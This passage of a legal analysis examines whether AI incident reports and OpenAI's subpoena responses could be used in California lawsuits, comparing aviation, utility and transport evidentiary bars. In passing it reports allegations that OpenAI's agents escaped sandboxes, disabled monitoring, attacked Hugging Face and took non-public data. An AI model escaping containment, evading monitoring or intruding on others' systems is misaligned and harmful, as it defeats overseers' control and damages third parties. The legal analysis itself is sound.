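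The notices to those organizations are useful in themselves because OpenAI wrote them and a recipient can normally give its copy to anyone. If the few dozen messages the state received were notices of this kind, the state was missing most of the notices.

#### How secret is a subpoena response?

Section 11183 of the Government Code makes it a misdemeanor for an officer to reveal confidential business information obtained by investigative subpoena, with some exceptions. The department can present the evidence in court, and it can share it with prosecutors and enforcement agencies elsewhere if they agree to keep it confidential. An officer can also disclose it when called to testify.

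Section 11183 forbids disclosure, so OpenAI's subpoena response is better protected in the state's hands than an SB 53 incident report. A private litigant who subpoenaed the Attorney General for OpenAI's documents would therefore face an argument that the official information privilege is absolute. The litigant would point to section 11183's exception for testimony in court, and it is unclear who would win.

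Section 11183 protects answers to written questions and documents obtained by subpoena, so it may not protect what OpenAI's representatives said in voluntary briefings. It also binds only public officers, so a litigant can ask OpenAI directly for everything it gave the state.

### What the state cites

In California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state brings two claims. One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state uses several of OpenAI's own statements:

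- its admission to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing;
- its public reports of 27 loss-of-control incidents;
- its explanation that it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later;
- its repeated assurances that it tested models in secure sandboxes and monitored them closely;
- its October report on agents that could disable monitoring, and a November research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

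The state says that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, so it offers them to show that the company made them rather than to prove that they were true. The hearsay rule does not apply to statements used that way. The state offers the other items as true, and they should be admissible as the company's own statements.

The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. An agent also allegedly took non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The state says that OpenAI and others identified similar attacks after July, so OpenAI may not have known about the June incident at the time. If so, the incident would be stronger evidence of what better monitoring would have found than of what the company knew.

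Another allegation concerns a test run on September 20, after OpenAI announced tighter security. An agent allegedly escaped its sandbox and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two hours until human reviewers stepped in, IBTimes UK reported. The state can use this episode to argue that the problem continued after the company tried to fix it.

#### What "more than 80" proves

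OpenAI's reported admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times is the most important statement in the complaint, and people have already begun to misread it. Bonta's office described the Hugging Face attack as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents," which sounds like 80 attacks, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

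OpenAI could contest what the number means, because a count of every agent that reached a forbidden website will be higher than a count of break-ins alone. In September, OpenAI adopted a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain," Reuters reported. A company with such a policy will tend to report more minor events, and it can fairly object if an opponent treats them all as serious. OpenAI also says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

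Keeping the number out of evidence would be harder. If an authorized representative gave it to the Attorney General's office, it is OpenAI's statement, whether written or spoken. The company would have a better objection if it gave the number during settlement talks rather than in ordinary answers to an investigator, because section 1152 of the Evidence Code generally bars using statements made in negotiating a compromise to prove liability.

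How a court counts violations also affects the penalties. The state has sued two OpenAI entities and wants $2,500 from each for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted each person whom a misleading statement reached. The state also wants an injunction controlling how OpenAI tests its models, which may matter more to the company than the fines.

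### How the evidence would work at trial

A judge will probably decide this case without a jury. The California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that there is no right to a jury when the government sues for an injunction and civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. California courts also treat a request to abate a public nuisance as a matter for a judge. Arguments that evidence would inflame jurors will therefore carry less weight than in a private negligence suit, but the hearsay rule will still apply.

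That rule could make METR's investigation harder to use as evidence. METR is independent of OpenAI, so its findings are not automatically OpenAI's statements. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri has cited "independent reports" among the things the company published after the attack, according to the Associated Press. If he meant METR's, the state could argue that OpenAI had adopted its findings, which would make them admissible against the company under section 1221 of the Evidence Code. But publishing a report does not necessarily mean agreeing with it, and a judge would want clearer proof.

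The state could instead call METR's researchers to testify about what they saw, but it could not simply have its own expert repeat METR's conclusions. In *People v. Sanchez* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that an expert may rely on outside reports in forming an opinion but may not present their case-specific facts as true unless independent evidence proves them or a hearsay exception applies.

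The agents' messages may be easier to use. California's hearsay rule applies to statements by people, and in *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), a case about a red-light camera, the California Supreme Court held that photographs and data generated by a machine are not hearsay. The same reasoning could extend to what the agents wrote on their message board. But an agent's explanation of its motives is very different from a camera's time stamp, and a judge might accept the messages as proof of what the agents did while doubting them as proof of why they did it.

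The rule on subsequent remedial measures may limit the state's use of OpenAI's accounts of its repairs, which describe more isolated sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access. Liability under the Unfair Competition Law does not generally depend on fault, so the state can argue that the rule does not apply to that claim. That argument is weaker for the nuisance claim, because the state alleges there that OpenAI acted knowingly.

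OpenAI will probably want the judge to hear about the repairs anyway. Courts do not normally order a company to stop doing something it is unlikely to do again, so evidence of better safeguards would help OpenAI resist an injunction. Since its own blog posts would be hearsay, it would have to call engineers to testify, and the state could question them about September 20.

OpenAI's public defense could also bring other developers' records into the case. Pusateri complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If the company argues at trial that its precautions were normal for the industry, other companies' incident reports become relevant. OpenAI would probably have to subpoena Cal OES for them, and Cal OES would have good reason to claim the official information privilege, particularly for companies not in the lawsuit.

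### What OpenAI loses by giving a regulator privileged documents

OpenAI's reluctance to hand over documents may come from the risk of waiving privilege. A company that gives privileged documents to a regulator usually loses the privilege against everyone else, including private plaintiffs.

The leading California case is the Court of Appeal's *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004). McKesson, a drug distributor, discovered accounting irregularities at a software company it had just bought, and its share price collapsed. Its lawyers investigated, and McKesson gave their report and interview memoranda to federal securities regulators and prosecutors, who agreed to keep them confidential. When investors sued and asked for the same documents, the court held that, despite the confidentiality agreements, McKesson had waived both the attorney-client privilege and the protection for its lawyers'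 work.

The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), which arose from a dispute over the rights to Superman. A lawyer for the heirs of the character's creators gave prosecutors documents that he said had been stolen from his office, so they would investigate the theft. The prosecutors promised not to share the documents with private parties, but the court let the heirs' opponent, DC Comics, obtain them. It rejected "selective waiver," the idea that a company can waive privilege for the government alone. Only one federal appeals court has broadly accepted that idea.

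In *Pacific Pictures*, a lawyer's disclosure counted as voluntary even though he had received a grand jury subpoena, because he had asked for the subpoena himself and had not claimed privilege in response. A subpoena from the Attorney General does not oblige OpenAI to surrender privileged documents, so if it surrenders them anyway, it will struggle to show that it had no choice.

California makes an exception to waiver for disclosures made under coercion. In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2008), the Court of Appeal found no waiver when energy companies gave privileged material to federal investigators under heavy pressure. A developer could try the same argument if a regulator had threatened it with severe consequences for claiming privilege.

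The risk of waiving privilege is a good reason to withhold a lawyer's analysis of the attack, but it justifies withholding little else. OpenAI would lose no privilege by producing system logs and engineers' ordinary messages. Messages to outsiders are rarely privileged, so it is harder to understand why OpenAI redacted parts of the few dozen it gave the state. It could have other reasons, such as security or the recipients' privacy.

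If OpenAI gives a privileged memo to one investigator, all of its opponents could end up with it, and this risk grows with the number of investigators. Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has begun an industry-wide inquiry and that a 15-state group is seeking information from OpenAI about the attack.

### Using the documents in other lawsuits

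Any organization whose systems OpenAI's agents entered could sue, and its lawyers would begin by asking for the documents OpenAI produced to California. They would have to show only that the documents are relevant to their own case, without proving the state's case again. They could not rely on the complaint as proof, because the state makes allegations in it "on information and belief."

In May 2026, a court handling copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to produce depositions, or sworn pretrial testimony, from Elon Musk's lawsuit. Such testimony can save litigants in another case months of work, and it can be awkward for a company whose executives gave different explanations in different cases.

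Documents about the Hugging Face attack will not be relevant to every lawsuit against OpenAI. At least eight states are suing the company over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users, and it also faces lawsuits from people who blame its chatbot for a mass shooting in British Columbia. Sandbox logs would prove little in those cases. Board minutes or staff messages about putting growth ahead of safety could prove more, since Bonta blames the attack on that kind of culture. Another plaintiff seeking these documents would also have to get past any protective order in the California case.

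How much the public will learn depends partly on whether the case reaches trial. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could keep most of that account private.

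## The federal bar on accident investigators' reports

A developer that wants to keep its incident report from a jury may cite the federal rule on air crash reports. Since the 1930s, Congress has barred people suing over a crash from relying on the official report about it. That rule covers the conclusions of government investigators, whereas an SB 53 incident report is the company's own account, so juries could still read the incident report even if California copied the rule word for word.

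The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates airplane crashes and other transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent more. A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. § 1154(b), forbids anyone to put any part of an NTSB accident report into evidence, or to use it, in a civil action for damages over something the report mentions. The rule applies to defendants as well as plaintiffs, so an airline cannot use a report that clears it.

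### Why Congress made the rule

The rule grew out of a dispute over secrecy. In 1931, a Fokker airliner crashed in Kansas, killing the football coach Knute Rockne. The Commerce Department's Aeronautics Branch investigated crashes but had a policy of keeping its findings secret, and newspapers pressed it to publish them. In 1934, Congress provided for publication but barred litigants from using the reports. It kept a bar in the *Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938* and again in 1958 and 1974. The current wording dates from 1994.

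Aviation law therefore lets the public read the official report but keeps it out of damages suits. Under SB 53, by contrast, the public cannot demand to see incident reports, but a litigant may be able to use them.

Part 835 of the federal transport regulations, the NTSB's *Testimony of Board Employees* (2011), gives two main reasons for the bar. It is meant to keep the agency out of private lawsuits, which would take up its investigators' time and threaten its impartiality, and to stop the agency from having "an undue influence on litigation." Jurors who heard that federal experts had already found the cause of a crash might think they had little left to decide.

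The NTSB also decides a different question from the jury when it finds probable cause. Its investigations have no opposing parties and do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities, as Chief Judge Edwards explained in *Chiron Corporation v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1999). A pilot's mistake can be the probable cause of a crash even if the pilot took reasonable care.

The statute that created the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents, contains a bar similar to the one for the NTSB, according to the CSB's *Scope of permissible testimony*.

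### Separating facts from conclusions

Crash victims often need the investigators' findings because the wreckage may be gone by the time they sue. Courts spent decades working out how much of those findings victims could obtain.

One early case was *Universal Airline v. Eastern Air Lines* (1951), in the federal appeals court for Washington, D.C. Edwards cites it for the point that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then investigated crashes, should not have to produce its reports. The court also suggested that litigants could get the facts by questioning investigators in depositions. That year, another federal appeals court admitted an investigator's report on his examination of a plane's wreckage.

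Lawyers used government investigators' depositions in *Berguido v. Eastern Air Lines*, which the Third Circuit decided in 1963. Carlos Berguido Jr. died in 1955 when an Eastern plane crashed short of the runway at Jacksonville, Florida. A treaty limited the airline's liability to about $8,300 unless his family proved willful misconduct. The family's experts testified that the pilot had deliberately flown too low to look for the runway. They relied on figures for the plane's speed, tilt and rate of descent just before impact, which two investigators had given in their depositions. The jury found for the family.

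The airline argued that the statute barred the figures. The Third Circuit disagreed, holding that the bar is aimed mainly at official views on the probable cause of a crash, including individual investigators' opinions, and the figures contained no such views.

The family still lost its verdict, because the figures were hearsay. A Lockheed engineer working under one of the investigators had calculated them. The court ordered a new trial because it found that he must have made assumptions about the physical evidence, and the airline had no chance to question him about them. Two judges would have reheard the case, and one of them thought the record showed no such assumptions. Evidence that the statute does not bar must therefore still satisfy the ordinary rules, and a calculation that looks like a plain fact may depend on somebody's judgment.

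In 1975, the NTSB tried to settle the matter by amending its regulations to distinguish two kinds of document. A "Board accident report" contains the agency's determinations, including the probable cause, and the bar covers all of it. A "factual accident report" contains the results of an investigator's own inquiry. The NTSB states in the regulations that it does not object to the use of factual reports in court and that no statute forbids it. In a major investigation, factual reports include those of the specialist teams that study subjects such as the plane's structure.

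Some judges still allowed the use of factual parts of the agency's own report. Judge Garza's opinion for the Fifth Circuit in *Curry v. Chevron USA* (1985) concerned a helicopter that fell into the Gulf of Mexico minutes after taking off from an oil platform. The NTSB had concluded that a main rotor blade probably failed. The trial judge let the plaintiffs' expert use data from the report but not its conclusions.

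The plaintiffs objected that federal rules normally let experts rely on material that is itself inadmissible. They also argued that the manufacturer's lawyer had made the report admissible by mentioning it to the jury. The Fifth Circuit rejected both arguments because Congress had barred any use of the report's conclusions. It nevertheless ruled that a survivor's claim against the manufacturer should have gone to the jury, even without those conclusions.

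The facts in *Chiron* show why the NTSB wants to stay out of lawsuits. In 1996, a Federal Express cargo plane caught fire in flight and made an emergency landing. Investigators suspected a DNA synthesizer on board. Its owner, Chiron, and its manufacturer, PerSeptive, took part in the investigation and came to believe that something else had started the fire. The NTSB refused to give them the cargo list because Federal Express considered it a trade secret. Federal Express was also suing them, and they feared that a jury would see the report. They went to court for the list, hoping it would help them persuade the agency to change its findings.

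The D.C. Circuit dismissed their case, holding that the two companies had suffered no injury that would entitle them to sue, partly because nobody could use the report against them in a damages suit. Edwards wrote that the bar covers every part of the agency's report, including its factual sections. In his view, earlier judges had invented an exception for facts because they mistook investigators' reports for the agency's own, and the 1975 regulation made that exception unnecessary. Federal Express and the two companies could still get the underlying information from each other through ordinary discovery.

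The Ninth Circuit had already held in 1978 that the agency's reports are inadmissible.

People who think a report is wrong have little recourse. The D.C. Circuit later held that courts cannot review the NTSB's crash findings, according to the law firm Kreindler's *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review*. The man who brought the case had given the NTSB his own reconstruction of the flight, based partly on radar data, but the agency declined to change its conclusion. The lack of court review is easier to defend when juries in damages suits will not see the findings.

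### What investigators may say under oath

The NTSB's regulations also restrict its employees' testimony, because a lawyer could otherwise get around the bar by asking the lead investigator to testify about who was to blame. Employees may testify only to facts they learned firsthand that are not reasonably available elsewhere. They may refer to their own factual reports but may not give expert opinions or use the agency's accident report for any purpose.

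In a damages suit, current employees may answer written questions or give a deposition, but they may not testify in court. The agency's general counsel must approve the request first, and approval usually comes after the factual report is public. An employee testifies only once about each accident, so the lawyer who requests the deposition must find everyone else suing over that accident and invite them. Former employees may testify at trial, but the limits on what they may discuss still apply.

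These rules save the agency time but make lawsuits more expensive, because the families have to hire their own engineers to reach a conclusion the government may already have published.

### Cockpit recordings

Section 1154(a), unlike the bar on reports, limits discovery. A litigant cannot obtain voice or video recordings from cockpits or from vehicles such as trains, or any part of their transcripts that the NTSB has not published, unless a judge allows it.

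The judge must review the material privately. The judge may release a recording only after finding that the available transcript does not give the litigant enough information for a fair trial and that the recording is necessary to fill the gap. The judge must then issue a protective order that limits the recording to the case and to people who need it. If a jury hears the recording, the court must keep it under seal.

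This restriction is much stronger than anything in SB 53 because it applies to the litigants themselves, so a family cannot avoid it by asking the airline for the report instead of the NTSB. Someone suing an AI developer can ask the developer for the incident report.

In an AI case, the closest equivalent to a cockpit recording would be the logs of what a model did and wrote. Copying section 1154(a) word for word would not protect these logs, because the section covers only voice and video recorders. It does not cover the separate device that records a plane's speed and altitude, and model logs are more like that device's data than like pilots' conversations. A judge could still use the section's procedure for logs that contain users' private messages.

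### What companies write for the investigators

Aircraft operators must file their own accident reports with the NTSB, normally within 10 days, and attach statements from crew members who are able to give them. These reports are aviation's nearest equivalent to SB 53 incident reports.

The courts in *Berguido*, *Curry* and *Chiron* did not decide whether a jury can see the operator's form. The wording of section 1154(b) suggests it can, because the bar covers a report "of the Board" and the operator's form is a report to the Board. If an investigator's factual findings fall outside the bar, a company's own account should too. An injured passenger could then use the form against the airline as a party admission.

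The NTSB makes companies involved in an accident "parties" to the investigation to collect facts faster. Victims rarely get that role. Later in the investigation, an involved company may also write to the NTSB to propose its own findings and probable cause, under a regulation printed alongside the NTSB's *Testimony of Board Employees* (2012).

Such a submission is the company's document, so the same argument about wording applies. But it is closer to advocacy than a factual account, and a judge might worry that debating it would indirectly bring in the official conclusion. Parties must sign a statement that they are not taking part to prepare for litigation. The company could cite that promise to show that the process is meant to be separate from lawsuits, though the promise does not create a privilege.

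### If California copied the rule

Suppose the Legislature enacted section 1154(b) for AI incidents and replaced "the Board" with "the Office of Emergency Services."

| Document | Would the rule keep it out of a damages suit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Cal OES finding on the cause of an incident | Yes | It is the agency's own report |
| Cal OES's annual summary | Probably, if it mentions the incident | It is the agency's report, but it names no companies |
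| A Cal OES investigator's factual notes | Probably not, if California also copied part 835 | They contain no official conclusion |
| Incident report | No | The developer wrote it |
| Internal-use risk summary | No | The developer wrote it |
| Published framework or blog post | No | The developer wrote it |
| METR's report on the Hugging Face attack | No | METR is not a government agency |

The rule would change little for Maria Duarte, the warehouse worker in the invented ammonia leak. If Cal OES investigated and blamed Larkfield's untested network filter, she could not tell the jury about that finding, and her expert could not cite it as support. Larkfield likewise could not use a finding that the warehouse was at fault for leaving its refrigeration controls unprotected. Larkfield's own incident report, including its sentence about the February escape, would still be available to her.

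The copied rule would also not affect California's case against OpenAI, because the rule covers only actions for damages and the state is seeking civil penalties and an injunction. It would not block discovery either, so a litigant could still demand Cal OES's findings and use them to decide which engineers to question.

Section 1154(b) is an act of Congress, so state judges have to follow it too. A similar California statute might not work in federal court, because it would be a state rule of evidence, which federal judges would generally not apply.

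The reasons for the aviation rule do not fit a company's report very well. Nobody needs to keep a developer out of litigation about its own model, because the developer is already the defendant. Jurors are also unlikely to defer to a defendant's statement as they might to a neutral agency's.

A developer's best response comes from *Berguido*, where McLaughlin described the rule as a compromise between people who wanted complete secrecy, so that witnesses would be frank about what went wrong, and people who wanted litigants to have everything. Frankness matters in company reports too, although whether legal protection produces it is a separate question. But the compromise left the facts available to litigants, and an incident report consists mostly of facts.

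Such a rule would also have much less to protect in California. NTSB staff can enter an accident site, inspect and test any part of an aircraft, and decide how to run the tests. NTSB investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers send, but gives it no power to enter a company's offices, examine a model or collect logs. The director of Cal OES might be able to issue an investigative subpoena under general state law, but SB 53 does not require an inquiry.

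Unless Cal OES investigated an incident itself, it would base any conclusion largely on what the developer had told it. Excluding that conclusion would spare jurors a secondhand version of the company's account, but they could still read the company's own report. To exclude that report too, the Legislature would have to extend the rule from Cal OES's reports to reports made to it, as some other laws do for the accident reports that companies file.

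## Statutes that keep a company's own accident report out of court

Some laws keep a company's own accident report away from a jury. California has one for utilities, and Congress has passed others for railroads, trucking companies and hospitals. SB 53 contains nothing similar, and a California judge will probably infer that the Legislature left out such a protection on purpose, because it had examples in its own codes. Most of the laws that do protect reports exclude only the report itself, so a litigant can still prove the same facts with logs, witnesses and other records.

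### Utility accident reports in California

California utilities must report serious accidents to their regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Under Public Utilities Code section 315, neither an accident report filed with the commission nor the commission's own orders and recommendations about the accident may be "admitted as evidence in any action for damages" over the resulting death, injury or property damage.

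Lawsuits over the Eaton Fire show how the rule works. The fire started on January 7, 2025, in a canyon above Altadena, near Los Angeles, and killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 homes and other structures. Southern California Edison, whose transmission lines cross the canyon, reported it to the commission two days later. In its report, Southern California Edison (2025) said that the cause was unknown, that it was filing only "out of an abundance of caution," and that the live lines in the area had shown no electrical problems until more than an hour after the fire began. Lawyers for insurance companies had already told Edison to preserve evidence, so the company wrote the report with a lawsuit in mind, even though no jury in a damages suit could read the report.

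In a letter on January 27, Southern California Edison (2025) also disclosed that a fault on a distant line had briefly raised the current on the canyon's live lines at about 6:11 p.m., around the time the fire began. The letter listed the nearby towers, including one that carried a line no longer in service. In August 2026, government investigators concluded that electrical arcing on the out-of-service line had caused the fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key takeaways from investigation into Edison's role in the deadly Eaton fire* (2026).

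The first negligence trial is set for January 2027, and section 315 will keep both of Edison's documents from the jury. The victims' lawyers can still use Edison's electrical data or question its engineers to prove that the fault happened. The most damaging details so far came from other sources. According to a June court filing, equipment that should have sent stray power on the unused line safely into the ground was broken on the night of the fire.

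Section 315 doesn't stop anyone from obtaining a report. When someone asked for records of accidents in Edison's underground vaults, the company's lawyer claimed they were privileged, but the CPUC (1995) replied that the law "does not create an absolute privilege" for them. In *Resolution No. L-310*, the commission noted that releasing its investigation records could lead litigants to evidence they can use.

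The rule has also made the commission more willing to publish. In January 1998, the CPUC (1998) found that releasing reports might, despite section 315, encourage lawsuits and weaken utilities' positions in them. That December, the CPUC (1998) considered section 315 enough to protect utilities from any injury that release might cause. It repeated the point in its *Resolution No. L-278* (1999) and found that the public interest in secrecy did not clearly outweigh the interest in disclosure. Anyone can now read utilities' wildfire reports through the CPUC's *SED Staff Wildfire Investigations* page, which lists filings up to July 2026.

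In California, a utility's accident report is therefore public but inadmissible in a damages suit, while an AI developer's report is secret but probably admissible. In the Eaton litigation, Altadena residents can read Edison's reports, which the jury will never see. They cannot read most of the records about the fire's cause, because Edison and the plaintiffs' lawyers have had them sealed, though the jury may see them.

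#### Where the protection stops

Section 315 covers reports "filed with the commission," so a company can lose some of its benefit by repeating a report elsewhere. In a February 2025 press release about its latest filings on the Eaton Fire and the smaller Hurst Fire, which began the same day, Edison's parent company acknowledged that Edison "believes its equipment may be associated with the ignition of the Hurst Fire" (Edison International, 2025). Someone suing over the Hurst Fire could offer the press release instead of the filing. A judge might see this as a way around section 315, but the wording favors the plaintiff. The plaintiff would also have to show that Edison had authorized its parent to speak for it. AI developers often describe incidents on their blogs, and a law modeled on section 315 would not cover those posts.

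Section 315 also applies only to damages suits, so it would not keep Edison's reports out of a criminal trial. The Los Angeles County District Attorney is still investigating the Eaton Fire. The section may not help Edison much in federal court either, because federal judges generally follow federal rules of evidence. The U.S. Justice Department has sued Edison over damage to National Forest land, according to KIRO 7's *Utility's idle transmission tower caused 2025 Eaton fire that killed 19*.

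A utility cannot use its own report to clear itself. After a small fire near Camarillo in January 2025, Southern California Edison (2025) told the commission in a letter that it believed a tractor-trailer had caused the fire by hitting a pole. If the fire had injured someone, Edison would have had to prove the collision without showing the jury that letter. Injured people sometimes want a report excluded too. In *Barrera v. Southern California Edison*, the plaintiffs asked the judge to exclude the commission's report and all references to it (*Plaintiffs' Motion in Limine No. 17 to Preclude the CPUC Report*, 2022).

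### Traffic accidents and hospital reviews

California has a broader rule for traffic accident reports. Under *Vehicle Code section 20013*, nobody may use one as evidence "in any trial, civil or criminal, arising out of an accident." The only exception is a certificate showing whether someone filed a required report. *Cal. Veh. Code § 40833* separately bars lawyers at a damages trial from referring "in any way" to the reports that drivers send to the Department of Motor Vehicles.

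People with a proper interest in an accident, such as the drivers and the injured, can still get the police report. Reports are kept confidential from everyone else to encourage people to report accidents fully and truthfully, according to the court in *State of California ex rel. Department of Transportation v. Superior Court*. But the confidentiality does not cover every fact in a report. In *Davies v. Superior Court* (1984), a plaintiff who blamed a crash on a highway's design wanted information about earlier crashes in the same place. The state objected that it could only compile this information from confidential reports. The California Supreme Court ruled for the plaintiff because the confidentiality did not cover data drawn from the reports, according to Advocate's *Redacted! Sorry, but I'd like the names, please*. The ruling was limited to data that did not identify witnesses.

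Section 1157 of the Evidence Code protects hospital peer review, in which committees of doctors and other professionals assess the quality of their colleagues' care. Unlike section 315, it blocks discovery but does not generally ban using the material at trial. A patient suing for malpractice cannot demand the committee's records or make most of its members testify about a meeting. The Legislature passed it in 1968, a year after an appeals court let a malpractice plaintiff seek such records.

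Among other exceptions, Section 1157 does not protect what a doctor said at a meeting if that doctor is a party to a lawsuit over the matter under review. In *West Covina Hospital v. Superior Court* (1986), the California Supreme Court held that a doctor who attended a meeting may choose to testify about it. The patient's medical chart is not a committee record, so the patient can get it in the usual way.

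### Why the omission from SB 53 matters

A plaintiff such as Maria Duarte, the warehouse worker hurt in the invented Larkfield ammonia leak, can argue from these laws that the Legislature knows how to keep a report out of discovery and how to keep one out of a trial, and did neither in SB 53. The Vehicle Code is the best comparison because it makes accident reports confidential in one section and inadmissible in the next, section 20013. SB 53 exempts reports from the public records law, which is a counterpart to the confidentiality section, but it has no counterpart to section 20013.

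The Court of Appeal accepted a similar argument in *Cloud*, the employment case against Litton. California's Code of Civil Procedure also bars judges from inserting "what has been omitted" when they interpret a statute.

A developer could reply that the omission was an oversight, since SB 53's drafters may never have considered what would happen at a trial. Section 315 and the two Vehicle Code rules also long predate concerns about AI, so they are weak evidence of what lawmakers intended in 2025. The inference that lawmakers left out an evidentiary bar on purpose would be stronger if they had debated one for SB 53 and voted it down.

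This reply has some force, but it would probably not change the result. Relevant evidence is admissible by default, so Duarte does not have to prove that the Legislature thought about trials. Even if the Legislature overlooked the question, the developer would still need a statute that excludes the report.

The developer could also argue that admitting a report would defeat SB 53's purpose, because reading it aloud in court could threaten public safety as much as releasing it would. That risk is a good reason to black out a dangerous passage or seal an exhibit, but excluding the whole report would go further than safety requires.

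Lawmakers may also have a good reason to protect utilities and not AI developers, because a company that must open its equipment to investigators has a better claim to some protection in return. Under *Public Utilities Code section 316*, electric companies must cooperate fully with the commission's investigations of major accidents on overhead lines, even while someone is suing them, and must give it immediate access to physical evidence when it asks. An AI developer only has to send Cal OES a short statement.

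### Railroads and trucking companies

Congress began protecting railroads' accident reports in 1910. The current law, 49 U.S.C. § 20903 (*Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages*), covers both the reports railroads must file and the government's own investigation reports. No part of either "may be used in a civil action for damages" over a matter mentioned in the report.

The word "used" makes this stricter than California's rule for utilities, which only forbids admitting a report as evidence. An expert witness for an injured rail passenger could not rely on the railroad's report, just as the expert in *Curry*, the helicopter case, could not rely on the official conclusions. An expert in a California wildfire case could argue more strongly for relying on a utility's report, although state law would still limit what the expert could repeat to the jury.

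The railroad rule also covers some employee statements. When a railroad tells the government that a worker's mistake contributed to an accident, it must notify the worker, who can submit a written response. Federal regulations treat these papers as part of the railroad's report, so the rule keeps out the worker's account along with the company's. If California wrote an AI law this way, an engineer's written objection to the official account could become inadmissible only because the developer had to attach it.

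The trucking law, 49 U.S.C. § 504(f), covers accident reports that the Secretary of Transportation requires from motor carriers and the government's reports of its investigations. No part of them "may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages" related to a matter they mention. Trucking companies must also keep a register of their crashes, and many review internally whether each one was preventable. Whether section 504(f) covers those records depends on what counts as a report "required by the Secretary." A company has a stronger argument for protecting the register, which the government requires, than for protecting a voluntary preventability review.

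The same question would arise if California copied the trucking law for AI. The incident report would clearly be a required report, but the developer's investigation would be harder to classify. No rule requires an investigation, although the developer can hardly write an accurate report without one.

Neither the railroad law nor the trucking law mentions discovery, so a judge has to decide whether demanding a report in a lawsuit counts as using it. Congress expressly named discovery in another transport law, which suggests that demanding a report does not count as using it.

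### Highway hazard data and *Pierce County v. Guillen*

Another law protects data about dangerous roads. The federal government pays states and counties to fix hazardous places, but they must first survey their roads to find them. States complained that the surveys would give ready-made evidence to anyone who crashed before the repairs. Some refused to comply, according to a legal study from the National Academies Press.

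In 1987, Congress responded with section 409 of title 23 of the U.S. Code, which kept data "compiled" for the safety programs out of evidence in damages suits. Some state courts held that litigants could still demand the data in discovery, so Congress added discovery to the ban in 1991. Other courts held that the ban covered only what an agency had created for the program, not records gathered from elsewhere. In 1995, Congress changed "compiled" to "compiled or collected." CounselStack's *Discovery and admission as evidence of certain reports and surveys* explains that Congress renumbered the section in 2021 and that the current text is at 23 U.S.C. § 407.

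The leading case concerned the word "collected." On July 5, 1996, Clementina Guillen-Alejandre died in a car accident at an intersection in Pierce County, Washington. Several months earlier, the county had asked for federal money to improve the intersection, and the government had refused. The government approved the county's second application three weeks after the accident.

Lawyers for the husband, Ignacio Guillen, asked the county for the intersection's accident history. They said they wanted only the underlying accident records, not anything written specifically for the improvement project. The county refused, claiming that section 409 protected the records. The family sued under the state's public records law, and then sued the county for negligence in failing to install proper traffic controls.

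The records dispute was about five items: a State Patrol list of accidents, two collision diagrams by a county employee, police accident reports, and a draft memorandum from the county's public works director. The trial judge ordered the county to hand over all five. An appeals court protected only the memorandum, because the director had prepared it for the funding application. The Washington Supreme Court read section 409 to protect even ordinary police records that the county had collected for the application, but held that Congress had no power to protect such records.

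In a unanimous opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court considered three ways of reading the law. A sheriff might write a report on a crash, for example, and the public works department might later copy it for its federal application.

- The county argued that section 409 would then protect the report everywhere, including in the sheriff's own files.
- The Guillen family argued that it protected only documents that the public works department had created, so a litigant could get the report from either office.
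- The federal government argued that it protected the copy in the public works department but not the original in the sheriff's office.

The court adopted the federal government's reading. Justice Thomas explained that courts interpret evidentiary privileges narrowly because privileges get in the way of finding the truth, a principle that counted against the county. The family's reading was the narrowest, but it would have made the 1995 amendment pointless, since Congress had added "collected" to cover material that came from elsewhere.

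Section 409 was meant to stop the safety funding program from making lawsuits easier, but Thomas found no sign that Congress wanted to make plaintiffs "worse off than they would have been" if the program had never existed. People could get accident reports from the sheriff before the program began, so they could still get the sheriff's originals afterwards.

The court also upheld the law as a valid regulation of interstate commerce. Congress could reasonably believe that protecting the data would make officials more diligent in collecting it and more candid about hazards. The decision shows that Congress can bar evidence from state courts, at least to improve road safety. The court did not decide the family's separate argument that the law interfered with the states' control over their own courts, because the Washington court had not ruled on it.

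*Guillen* would help Duarte if California adopted a similar law for AI incidents. Larkfield's engineers would have kept logs of their model's actions even without SB 53, and attaching a copy to a report should not protect the originals. Her lawyers would need to word their request carefully, as Guillen's lawyers did, and ask for the logs as the company ordinarily kept them.

Duarte would have a harder time with documents that Larkfield wrote after the leak. In *Guillen*, separate offices held records for different purposes, so the two sets were easy to tell apart. At Larkfield, the same people might investigate both to fix the model and to prepare the report for Cal OES, and the company would claim that they had compiled everything for the report. A judge would have to sort the documents one by one, which would make a lawsuit slower and more expensive even if Duarte won most of the arguments.

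### Reports about medical devices

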